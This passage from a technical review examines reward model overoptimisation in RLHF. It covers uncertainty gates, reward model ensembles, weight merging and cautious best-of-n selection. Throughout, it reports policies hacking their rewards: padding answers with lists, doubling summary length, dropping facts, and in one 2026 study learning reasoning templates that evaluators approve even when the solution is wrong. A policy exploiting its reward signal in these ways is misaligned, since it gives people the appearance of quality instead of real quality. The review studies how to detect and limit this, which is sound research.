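| Treatment of a response above the threshold | What a threshold of 0 would do |
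|---|---|
| Discard it | Leave nothing to train on |
| Subtract a fixed penalty from its reward | Lower every reward equally, so training would soon proceed as if there were no penalty |
| Replace its reward with a fixed low value | Make all rewards equal, leaving only the KL term, which keeps the policy near its starting point |

The second row follows from how PPO uses the value function. If every reward falls by 5, the value function learns to predict rewards that are 5 lower, so the same responses still do better or worse than predicted. A threshold of 0 would then give roughly the same result as a threshold of infinity. The caption fits discarding best, though replacing the reward would also leave the policy almost unchanged.

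The choice affects how to interpret the weaker results at thresholds of 10 and 30. Lou and colleagues say that fewer responses had acceptable uncertainty at these thresholds, which left too little useful data. If PPO discarded the other responses, using more prompts should solve the problem.

If the penalty replaced the rewards of uncertain responses, more prompts might make things worse. Suppose ordinary rewards run from 0 to 4 and every uncertain response gets −5. Even the worst familiar response then scores 5 points more than any uncertain one, while familiar responses differ from each other by at most 4. The policy would learn mainly to write familiar responses, and a smaller penalty would fix this.

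Shorter training could produce the same pattern here too. If PPO discards responses, a threshold of 0 gives no training and an infinite threshold gives the most. If the policy with the infinite threshold has trained past its best point, some threshold in between will do better even if the discarded responses are no worse than the others. Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model would test this. If the gated policy still did better, the improvement would come from better rewards and not just from staying closer to the SFT model.

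The best finite threshold was also the loosest one tested. The true optimum could be 50, 100 or 500, and the results don't show where the benefit begins to disappear. But they suggest that a mild gate works better than a strict one.

Some of the differences between thresholds could be due to chance. With 805 instructions, a win rate of 60.2 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. Choosing the best of three thresholds on the same test also tends to overstate its win rate slightly, an effect called the optimiser's curse. If all three were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest win rate would be too high by about 1.5 points on average. A fresh set of instructions would give a fairer estimate for the chosen threshold.

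### Which uncertainty did the gates use?

Lou and colleagues describe both gates in terms of the single URM, whose predicted variance they call aleatoric. Yet they attribute the DPO and PPO results to URM's epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) about the policy's responses. They justify this by noting that URM predicted larger variances for the multiplication problems in their earlier test.

The ensemble built for best-of-n could also have scored the DPO responses. This would have taken about three times as much scoring, but no extra policy training. A direct comparison could have shown whether disagreement between reward models finds harmful pairs better than predicted variance does.

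The PPO thresholds hint at what the variance was measuring. HelpSteer 2 rates five attributes from 0 to 4. The variance of one attribute's ratings is at most 4, when half are 0 and half are 4, so the five variances add up to at most 20. If the thresholds apply to this sum on the original scale, a gate at 30 or 50 affects only responses for which URM predicts more variance than any set of ratings could have.

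Lou and colleagues report that moving the threshold from 50 to 30 noticeably changed the amount of usable data. Either they measured uncertainty on a larger scale, or URM's predictions for many of the policy's responses could not describe human ratings. The second possibility would support their explanation, because the gate would be catching responses on which URM had failed rather than ones people disagree about.

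The thresholds don't carry over to the URM that developers can download. Its model page, LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, describes the squared-error version, whose standard deviations shrank to around 0.01. That version's five variances would add up to about 0.0005, so a threshold of 10 would exclude nothing. The page also advertises the alignment results, although those came from the maximum-likelihood version.

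### What the mismatch explanation predicts

Lou and colleagues believe that URM did badly without a filter because it wasn't trained to match the SFT model, so many of the policy's responses were out-of-distribution for it. They write that the recommended reward model closely matches that policy.

They don't name the recommended model, but OpenRLHF's public models illustrate one way a reward model can match its policy. OpenRLHF's *Llama 3 8b rm mixture* started from an SFT model and was then trained on a mixture of preference datasets. The reward model in the iterative DPO recipe also came from OpenRLHF and started from the same SFT model. In that recipe, the policy generated two responses per prompt over nine rounds, and its average score on a two-turn test rose from 7.69 to 8.25. So a reward model that starts from the policy's weights can work well without an uncertainty filter.

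However, a reward model could start from the policy's weights and still learn only from comparisons of other models' responses. It might process the policy's text much as the policy does, but be no better at predicting which responses people prefer. The two reward models in the experiment also learned from different data, so their starting weights may not explain the difference between them.

If mismatch is the right explanation, the same filter should help the recommended reward model much less, because removing half of its pairs would mostly throw away good data. If the filter helped both reward models equally, shorter training or the removal of close calls would be a better explanation. Testing this would require only one more version of the DPO experiment.

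URM should also be more uncertain about the SFT model's responses than about held-out responses from HelpSteer 2. The multiplication problems can't show this, since a policy answering everyday instructions rarely responds with just a number. Xu and colleagues provide some indirect support, as they grouped pairs by the predicted difference in reward and found consistently higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution data. But their estimator measures distance from the training data, while URM predicts a spread of ratings.

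The benefit of gating should then grow as training moves the policy away from text like the reward model's training data. A fixed threshold excludes more responses as this happens, while a filter that keeps half the pairs always removes the same share. If 90 percent of the pairs are unfamiliar and the filter keeps every familiar one, 80 percent of the pairs it keeps are still unfamiliar. In an early round where only 10 percent are unfamiliar, the same filter removes at least four familiar pairs for every unfamiliar one.

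Training the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's responses should reduce the need for a filter. If a few thousand such comparisons made URM work as well without the filter as with it, that would be strong evidence that the problem was a mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses. If the filter still helped just as much, the cause would more likely be responses of similar quality, disagreement between people, or too many updates.

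## Do ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimisation?

Ensembles of reward models make overoptimisation slower and milder, but they don't reliably prevent it. An ensemble helps when its models make different mistakes, because few responses then get an inflated score from all of them, but it doesn't help with mistakes they all make. Much of the evidence comes from two 2023 studies that tested ensembles in both best-of-n and PPO but reached different conclusions about how much ensembles protect against overoptimisation.

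### An experiment with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human annotators. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five reward models on these labels, with model sizes from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. Since human annotators often disagree, the researchers also made a noisy copy of the data by reversing a random 25 percent of the labels.

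The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. With reward models of 44 million parameters, choosing responses by the ensemble gave a final gold score about 30 percent higher than choosing by a single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75 percent. Choosing by the mean of the five scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, and the gold score eventually fell as n grew. The two more cautious rules, which use the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, prevented this.

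These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale. Comparing the choices prompt by prompt avoids this problem. With noisy labels and the same 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice about 58 percent of the time under each of the three rules. So although the mean overoptimised, it did almost as well as the cautious rules at n = 12,500.

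The choice of rule mattered more in PPO. This table gives the ensemble's win rate against single reward models, in percent, with noisy labels:

| Size of each reward model | Method | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Without a KL penalty, even the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation in PPO. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that the final gold score was lower. The ensemble kept its advantage when the researchers extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and when they reversed 35 percent of the labels.

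Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but by only about 20 percent when the reward included the variance penalty. The penalty therefore kept the policy among responses on which the models agreed.

Choosing one good reward model instead of using an ensemble would have been hard, because validation loss, the usual measure of quality, did not show which models would overoptimise. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

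### An experiment with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and of replies from a helpful assistant. For a third task, they trained reward models to judge whether a summary of a news article was consistent with it. Each ensemble had five members of 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The members differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model and, for the largest reward models, also with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data.

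In their best-of-n results, other reward models scored the chosen summaries lower than the model that chose them. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for its pick. Models with the same pretraining gave these picks 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. That is 89 percent of the improvement for models with the same pretraining and 76 percent for models with different pretraining. Even the 76 percent may overstate how much of the improvement is real, since it can include errors that all the models share.

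The reward models also disagreed more as PPO training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and between models with different pretraining. The researchers measured this by having the models rank five summaries from the current policy every 2,000 steps. Some of the increase may be because the policy's five summaries had become more similar to each other, which makes them harder to rank.

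Ensembles with different pretraining seeds usually gave the best results. This table shows how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries beat a single summary from the policy, in percent, according to the larger T5 model:

| Rule | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
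| Lowest score | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |

An ensemble of the largest models that differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3 percent with the mean, less than half of the way from 85.3 to 90.0. The rule for combining scores made much less difference than using an ensemble. The cautious rules did slightly better for the smallest models, and the mean did better for the others. On the assistant task, too, the mean got the highest average score at the largest size, and the lowest-score rule got the worst.

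PPO exposed the limits of the ensembles. The next table shows the policy's average score from the larger T5 model on the assistant task, when the smallest reward models supplied the reward:

| KL coefficient | One reward model | Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds | Ensemble, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Both ensembles in the table used the mean of their members' rewards. The coefficient decreases down the table, which gives the policy more freedom to optimise the reward. With the single reward model, the score is already past its peak at a coefficient of 0.05. With the ensemble that varies pretraining, the score still improves at 0.05 but falls at 0.025. Subtracting the standard deviation didn't prevent this fall, and gave a score of only 0.64 at 0.025. With the largest reward models, the same kind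 of ensemble showed no decline even at 0.01.

That last result may be less reliable than it looks, because the evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models and may have made the same errors. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the PPO policies trained with the largest reward models showed more reward hacking, and their win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point.

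Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the policies had learned from training against the 770-million-parameter reward models. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of the human-labelled responses were lists. After PPO with an ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the original post were also twice as long. News summaries, which were rewarded for consistency with the article, became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article. All these ensembles had members with different pretraining.

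The researchers conclude that all the members agreed these habits were improvements. The evidence is less clear for lists. When used alone, only three of the five members brought the share of lists to about 50 percent, so taking the lowest score might have discouraged lists more than taking the mean did. The researchers tracked these habits only with the mean.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

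Suppose five reward models score two answers to a question. Each model has its own small errors, and all five have learned to add 2 points for a list:

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2 | 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 2.2, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Padded list | 1 | 2.8, 3.1, 3.0, 3.2, 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.14 |

The padded list has the higher mean, median and lowest score. A variance penalty subtracts the same amount from both answers' scores, and a gate either admits both or rejects both. Five models with no shared error could have produced the same ten scores if the list were really worth 3. The two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so no other rule for combining them would help.

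Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. Write each model's score as q + b + eⱼ, where q is the true quality, b is the error that all the models share and eⱼ is model j's own error. If b and the separate errors are independent, then for k models

variance of the mean's error = Var(b) + Var(e)/k

average disagreement = Var(e) · (k − 1)/k

Here, disagreement means the variance of the k scores for one response. Adding models shrinks the second term of the first formula but doesn't change Var(b), the variance of the shared error, and disagreement doesn't depend on b. If shared and separate errors have equal variance, any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five such models then reduces error variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand can't do better than two independent ones.

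In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four evaluators were about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low, because they estimated true quality with another learned model. When that model makes a mistake, all four evaluators appear to be wrong in the same direction, as if they shared an error.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's reward closer to the ideal. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve it. This can hold only if the models' errors cancel out as n grows. If the models share an error b, their average converges to q + b instead of q, however many models a developer adds.

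Afrin and Shihab also tested the rules on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five evaluators chose among them. On the 120 test problems, choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time. The lowest score and the uncertainty penalty each gave 10.8 percent, which is not a meaningful difference. A perfect selector would have reached 37 percent. Using five evaluators instead of one raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points on average, but it considerably reduced how much the chosen answer's quality was overestimated. Only 3 percent of the small model's answers were correct, so this was an unusually hard selection problem.

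A policy can also learn to exploit errors that the reward models share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on maths using the judgements of several language models. Their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. The policy had learned reasoning templates that most of the evaluators approved of even when the solution was wrong.

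Detecting such an error requires information from outside the ensemble, such as results from a program that checks answers or judgements from people who read the policy's current outputs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues write that cautious rules "practically" eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, and that combining them with a small KL penalty does the same in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it, and that using the lowest score is usually worse than using the mean.

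Differences in the ensembles can't explain why the first study was more optimistic. Its five reward models all started from the same pretrained model, so they should have given less protection than the ensembles in which Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining.

The labels are a better explanation. In an experiment with a gold model, that model's scores define quality. Coste and colleagues' gold model had itself learned from human preferences. If it scored long answers higher than people would, the smaller reward models would have learned to do the same from its labels, and a policy that wrote longer answers would have seemed to improve. The experiment could detect only errors that the gold model didn't share.

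The added noise was also of a mild kind, because reversing labels at random hides the pattern in the data without replacing it with a false one. A reward model can memorise the reversed labels, but five models trained on the data in different orders will memorise them somewhat differently, and an ensemble can reduce these errors. But human mistakes often follow a pattern. If tired annotators tend to choose the longer answer, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

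An appendix to the study by Coste and colleagues contains an example of what a gold score might miss. One prompt asks for the airport closest to Seattle. After PPO with a single reward model, the policy repeated the same few statements about the airport. The cautious rules produced more readable answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably can't distinguish the right distance from a wrong one, so the errors wouldn't make their scores diverge.

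The two studies also applied different amounts of optimisation pressure. In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, where the KL divergence formula gives 8.4 nats, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at n = 64, where it gives 3.2. Eisenstein and colleagues may have stopped before the mean began to do badly. In PPO, however, they trained the policy for 20,000 steps at each setting, far longer than Coste and colleagues did, which may be why more of their runs ended in overoptimisation.

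Two effects could explain the results for the lowest-score rule. It guards against a large overestimate by one model, which is a bigger danger when the models are small or trained on noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is why cautious rules did well with their smallest models. But the rule also penalises good responses that a single model underrates, which should happen more often in a more diverse ensemble. On the Reddit summaries, with the largest models, the rule trailed the mean by 0.5 points when the members shared their pretraining and by 1.7 points when they didn't. On the assistant task, the difference in average score was about the same for both kinds of ensemble.

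A later experiment supports the idea that the type of labels matters. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) followed Coste and colleagues' procedure but trained their reward models on human comparisons. They used PPO to train policies with three rules for combining the scores of a four-model ensemble, and compared each policy with one trained with their own reward model. In one version of the test, their policy lost to the one trained with the mean, winning 12 percent of comparisons and losing 17 percent, with the rest tied. It beat the policy trained with the lowest score by 27 to 10 percent, and the one trained with a variance penalty by 17 to 10 percent. The experiment compares the three rules only indirectly and uses one small language model, but it suggests that the mean was the best of them, as it usually was for Eisenstein and colleagues.

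### Ensembles that share a network

Even where ensembles help, PPO has to run every member on every response. Fu and Xue found that with four reward models of 1.1 billion parameters each, scoring and training both took about four times as long as with one.

Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement when they increased the ensemble from three members to four, but little from four to five. A developer would therefore want at least four, and sharing most of the network between the members makes this practical. However, members that share so much may also make the same mistakes.

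Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three linear output layers, called heads, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 passes through the PPO data, the policy trained against a single reward model overoptimised in the usual way, while the policy trained against the three heads got higher gold scores. The three-headed model worked about as well as three separate reward models, and needed one pass through the comparisons, while each separate model was trained for three.

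This shows that sharing the network lost little performance compared with an ensemble of separately fine-tuned models. But those models had the same pretraining, so they already shared many of their errors. The experiment doesn't show that three heads could replace models with different pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues also chose three members, saying that earlier work had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth, but that isn't what Coste and colleagues reported. A larger ensemble of separate models might have outperformed the heads.

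Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble, each with three members: separate reward models, separate heads on a shared model, and separate heads with LoRA adapters on a shared model. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4 judged its answers. In best-of-n with 50 to 200 responses, separate models and LoRA did best. They ran PPO only with the two smaller designs, and LoRA did better than heads alone. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, the LoRA policy averaged 4.35 and the heads-only policy 4.20, each with an error margin of about 0.1. So the adapters probably help, but the evidence is weak.

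Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean reward worked about as well as using the mean alone. So in their experiments, the ensemble improved the policy mainly because averaging gave better reward scores, and the uncertainty estimate added little.

### Merging the models into one

If most of the benefit comes from averaging, a developer might try to average the models themselves. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, with different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders. They then averaged each weight across the models, which produced a single network that takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

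Averaging the reward models' weights works here because the models start from the same pretraining and stay close to it. In unrelated networks, weights in the same position can have different functions, so averaging them would normally produce nonsense. Weight averaging therefore can't use the different pretraining seeds that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their most diverse ensembles.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain how merging models differs from averaging their scores. Suppose each training run learns to use some feature of the text with probability p. For the feature to affect the score, the first layer has to detect it and the second layer has to give it weight. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence of p. Merging averages each layer's weights separately, so the feature's influence is the product of two averages, p². If one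 run in five memorises a quirk of some mislabelled examples, its influence is 0.2 in an ensemble but only 0.04 in a merged model.

An error that every run learns has p = 1, so it keeps its full influence in both an ensemble and a merged model. Merging can increase its influence relative to useful features. If every run learns to favour length and 80 percent of runs learn to check a fact, length has 1.25 times as much influence as the fact check in an ensemble and 1.56 times as much in the merged model.

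Ramé and colleagues ran their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. When they reversed 25 percent of the training labels, the merged reward model reproduced fewer of the reversed labels than an ensemble did, and was more accurate on summaries from new sources. It also chose better summaries in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning with a simpler algorithm than PPO, a policy trained with a merged model won 79.4 percent of comparisons with one trained with the best single reward model. The judge was the language model that had labelled the training data, so summaries that matched its biases were rated as better.

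Merging two models also gave better results than an ensemble of the same two. The researchers didn't test larger ensembles because of the cost, so we can't compare their results for six or ten merged models with ensembles of the same size. Merging delayed reward hacking, but quality still collapsed eventually. Going from six merged models to ten postponed the collapse but didn't raise peak quality.

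Fu and Xue compare ensembles with UMM-RM, a reward model that creates variety inside one network. They copy some of the network's layers into eight "experts". One expert processes all the text, and a small router selects from the other seven for each word or part of a word. After training, they merge the experts back into one set of layers, giving 75 percent of the weight to the expert that processes all the text. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but scoring is just as fast.

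In PPO, the version of UMM-RM trained with six routed experts active at a time beat the mean of a four-model ensemble, winning 22 percent of comparisons and losing 18 percent. The version with four active lost to the mean. Gold scores still fell after their peak. The reward models in these tests were weak, and the ordinary one ranked only 45 percent of helpfulness comparisons correctly, which is worse than guessing. UMM-RM may therefore help less if a developer starts with a good reward model.

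Merged models remain vulnerable to errors that their component models share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that when the preference data themselves favour a bias, WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking all scored biased responses above unbiased ones. With each of them, bias increased under PPO, and under best-of-n as the number of samples grew.

Merging also removes the measure of how much the members disagree, because a merged model returns only one number. To use a gate or an uncertainty penalty, the developer has to keep the separate models or add another way of estimating uncertainty.

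## Does avoiding uncertain responses improve best-of-n sampling?

Selection rules that avoid unusual or uncertain responses make best-of-n sampling less likely to get worse as n grows. It is less clear whether these rules identify responses with wrong scores. In the most detailed recent experiment, much of the gain may come from choosing answers in the required format. The rules help most when the reward model is weak, and one of them did worse than ordinary best-of-n when the reward model was strong.

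### How caution works

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block adapt curiosity, a technique that gives a reinforcement learning agent extra reward for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. Their method, caution, uses the prediction error as an estimate of unfamiliarity and subtracts it from the reward given by a single existing reward model.

A reward model processes text in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called features. Caution uses the features from the tenth layer, T(x, y), in three steps:

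1. The policy writes responses to a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label them.
2. A second network, the predictor P, learns to produce the same features from the same text, by minimising ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
3. For each of the n candidates, this squared error becomes the penalty α(x, y), and the user receives the candidate with the highest r(x, y) − λ·α(x, y).

The predictor should do well on responses like those it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. Training used at most 5,000 examples and requires a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the response with the reward model, so caution takes much less compute than an ensemble of five.

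However, α doesn't directly measure the reward model's uncertainty, because the predictor learns from the policy's responses as a proxy for the reward model's training data. A response unlike the policy's usual responses can therefore get a large penalty even if the reward model trained on thousands of similar ones.

### Results on three reasoning tests

Yu, Wu and Block used a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard has difficult reasoning tasks from outside maths. This table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the highest percentage at any n in brackets:

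| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K at n = 512, the combination beats the reward alone by 9.6 points, and it also beats the reward alone at its best n. The researchers write that the combination's accuracy rises steadily with n, but their figures show a small fall from 82.6 to 81.1.

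On the other two tests, combining the reward with the penalty at n = 512 does worse than using the reward alone at its best n. A developer who knew that smaller n could have done better without the penalty. The best rule on both tests ignores the reward. Yu, Wu and Block explain that the reward model relies on misleading patterns when problems are much harder than its training data.

The tables don't list the accuracy of a single response, but they give an upper limit on it. At n = 1 there is only one candidate, so every rule has the same accuracy, which can't be higher than any rule's best result. Apart from sampling noise, a single response is therefore right at most 77.0 percent of the time on GSM8K (the lowest peak in the researchers' further tests), 11.5 percent on MATH-500 and 17.3 percent on BigBench-Hard. The combination improves on a single response by at least 4 points on GSM8K.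 On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone gains at least 4.8 points, but the combination's 11.0 percent could be worse than a single response's accuracy. On MATH-500, even the penalty alone may have gained almost nothing.

### Penalty strength, random features and predictor size

In the experiments, λ works as a share. After putting the reward and the penalty on the same scale, the researchers gave the penalty a weight of λ and the reward a weight of 1 − λ. They also tried random network distillation, an older version of the technique in which the predictor learns to copy a network with random weights. These are the accuracies on GSM8K at n = 512:

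| λ | Features from the reward model | Features from a random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

The best setting gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward. Combining the two improves accuracy by 9.8 points over using the reward alone, but by only 1.2 points over using the penalty alone. Random features help much less, so it matters that the features come from a network that has learned something about answer quality.

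Predictors with lower prediction error were worse at detecting strange responses. Those with the same structure as the reward model had an error of 0.127, about half that of simpler predictors, but their accuracy at the largest n was 78.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for the simpler ones. A predictor that can reproduce the features of strange responses can't flag them. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by its training error, and needs some answers of known quality to compare predictors.

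Using deeper features, from the tenth layer instead of the second, also raised final accuracy from 77 to 84 percent, but this test had only 100 problems, so the gain is seven problems.

### Does the penalty find wrong scores or wrong formats?

Yu, Wu and Block print three responses that had high rewards but that the penalty moved down the ranking. One, about how much laundry three people do, had the highest reward of 1,000 responses and fell to 996th place. All three are wrong, but they also lack the last line that the prompt requires, which is four hash marks followed by the answer. The preferred responses they print are all correct and include this line. The examples therefore can't show whether the penalty lowers a response's rank for bad reasoning or for a missing line.

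The researchers partly acknowledge this. They write that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty alone at least filters those out. Filtering them out would raise accuracy only if the grading counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong.

The effect could explain most of the GSM8K result. Suppose 95 percent of the policy's responses follow the format, 81 percent of those are correct, and responses that don't follow the format get no credit. A single response then scores 77 percent on average. Picking any response in the right format, without judging the maths, scores 81 percent. The effect could also explain the reward model's decline. If the reward model gives long explanations higher scores, a larger n makes it more likely to select one that omits the last line or reaches the length limit, which was 500 tokens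 (words or parts of words) on GSM8K.

Following the format is useful, but a short program can check for it. A fair test would first remove every response without the required line, then compare the reward with and without the uncertainty penalty. If the penalty still raised the reward by several points, that would be good evidence that it detects inflated scores.

Majority voting would be another useful comparison. It picks the most common final answer among the n responses and needs no reward model. Caution also favours typical responses, so some of its benefit may come from typical answers often being right on problems the policy can usually solve. Yu, Wu and Block don't report majority voting, so we can't tell from their experiments whether caution beats this much simpler method.

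### What the theorem assumes

*From Curiosity to Caution* also proves that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of normally distributed features, and its true quality is a weighted sum of some of them. The reward model has the right weights for these relevant features but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If s is the standard deviation of the irrelevant part of the score divided by that of true quality, ordinary best-of-n achieves on average

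1 / √(1 + s²)

of the quality of the best candidate. This is 71 percent when s = 1. With caution, the average shortfall stays below a fixed amount however large n becomes. Since the best candidate's quality keeps growing, in proportion to √(log n), caution's share of it approaches 100 percent.

Ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving in this setting, only more slowly, so the theorem doesn't cover the fall in accuracy that caution is meant to prevent. The theorem also assumes that unusual features never make a response better, so penalising them can't do much harm. In practice, though, an unusual proof may be the only correct one.

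The theorem's predictor also differs from the one in the experiments. It trains only on responses without irrelevant features, although the policy's responses have them. If it trained on the policy's own responses, as in the experiments, it would learn to predict the irrelevant features too, and in the linear case the penalty would disappear. The theorem also uses a random network as the target, and that version did much worse on GSM8K.

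### Limiting how far selection can go

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) limit how much more likely selection can make any response than it was under the policy. They don't estimate uncertainty for each response. Their analysis uses two numbers for each prompt. The first, ε, is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's responses. The second, C, measures how rare the best answers are. If they make up 1 percent of the policy's responses, C is 100.

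Apart from constants, they prove that best-of-n falls short of ideal answers by at most

C · log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include good answers, and the second term rises because they are also more likely to include one with a rare reward error. If one response in 1,000 has a reward that is too high by 1, this adds only 0.001 to the average squared error, but a large set of candidates will probably include such a response.

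Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff κ for which the average of max( (r − κ)/β, 0 ) over these responses equals 1. The setting β controls how cautious the method is.
3. Use max( (r − κ)/β, 0 ) as each response's weight. Go through the responses, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

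As an example, suppose 1 percent of a policy's responses score 3, 9 percent score 1 and 90 percent score 0. The table shows how often each method would return each kind, assuming enough samples for the pessimistic method to reach its intended probabilities:

| Method | Score 3 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-512 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pessimism, β = 0.1 | 28% | 72% | 0% |
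| Pessimism, β = 0.5 | 7% | 25% | 68% |

With β = 0.1, the share of rare high-scoring responses stays at 28 percent however many samples the developer draws. This protects the user if those responses' scores are inflated. The developer can therefore increase n without lowering the guaranteed quality, although actual quality may still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

With the best β, which is about ε/√C, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound in general, except by a constant factor. Best-of-n has a worse guarantee, even with the best n. Reducing the reward model's error to an eighth of its original value reduces the bound for pessimism to an eighth, but the bound for best-of-n only to about a quarter. Developers still need to tune β, because its best value depends on ε and C, which they don't know.

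### Is this limit too conservative?

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n and report both as changes from the accuracy of a single response. These are the relative changes on GSM8K for Mistral-7B, an open language model, with up to 8,192 samples:

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +22.5% | +25.4% |
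| Llama, 3 billion | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Avoiding uncertain responses turns a loss in accuracy into a small gain with the weakest reward model, but reduces a large gain with the strongest. Choosing a better reward model improves accuracy far more than changing the selection rule. Each figure has an error margin of about 2 points.

The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers report the best β they tried but keep n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They found that the two methods perform similarly once n is also tuned. They attribute this to each answer being simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory already predicts good results for best-of-n. Pessimism is almost the same as best-of-n when β is very small, so the fact that it did worse with ArmoRM suggests that the values they tried weren't small enough.

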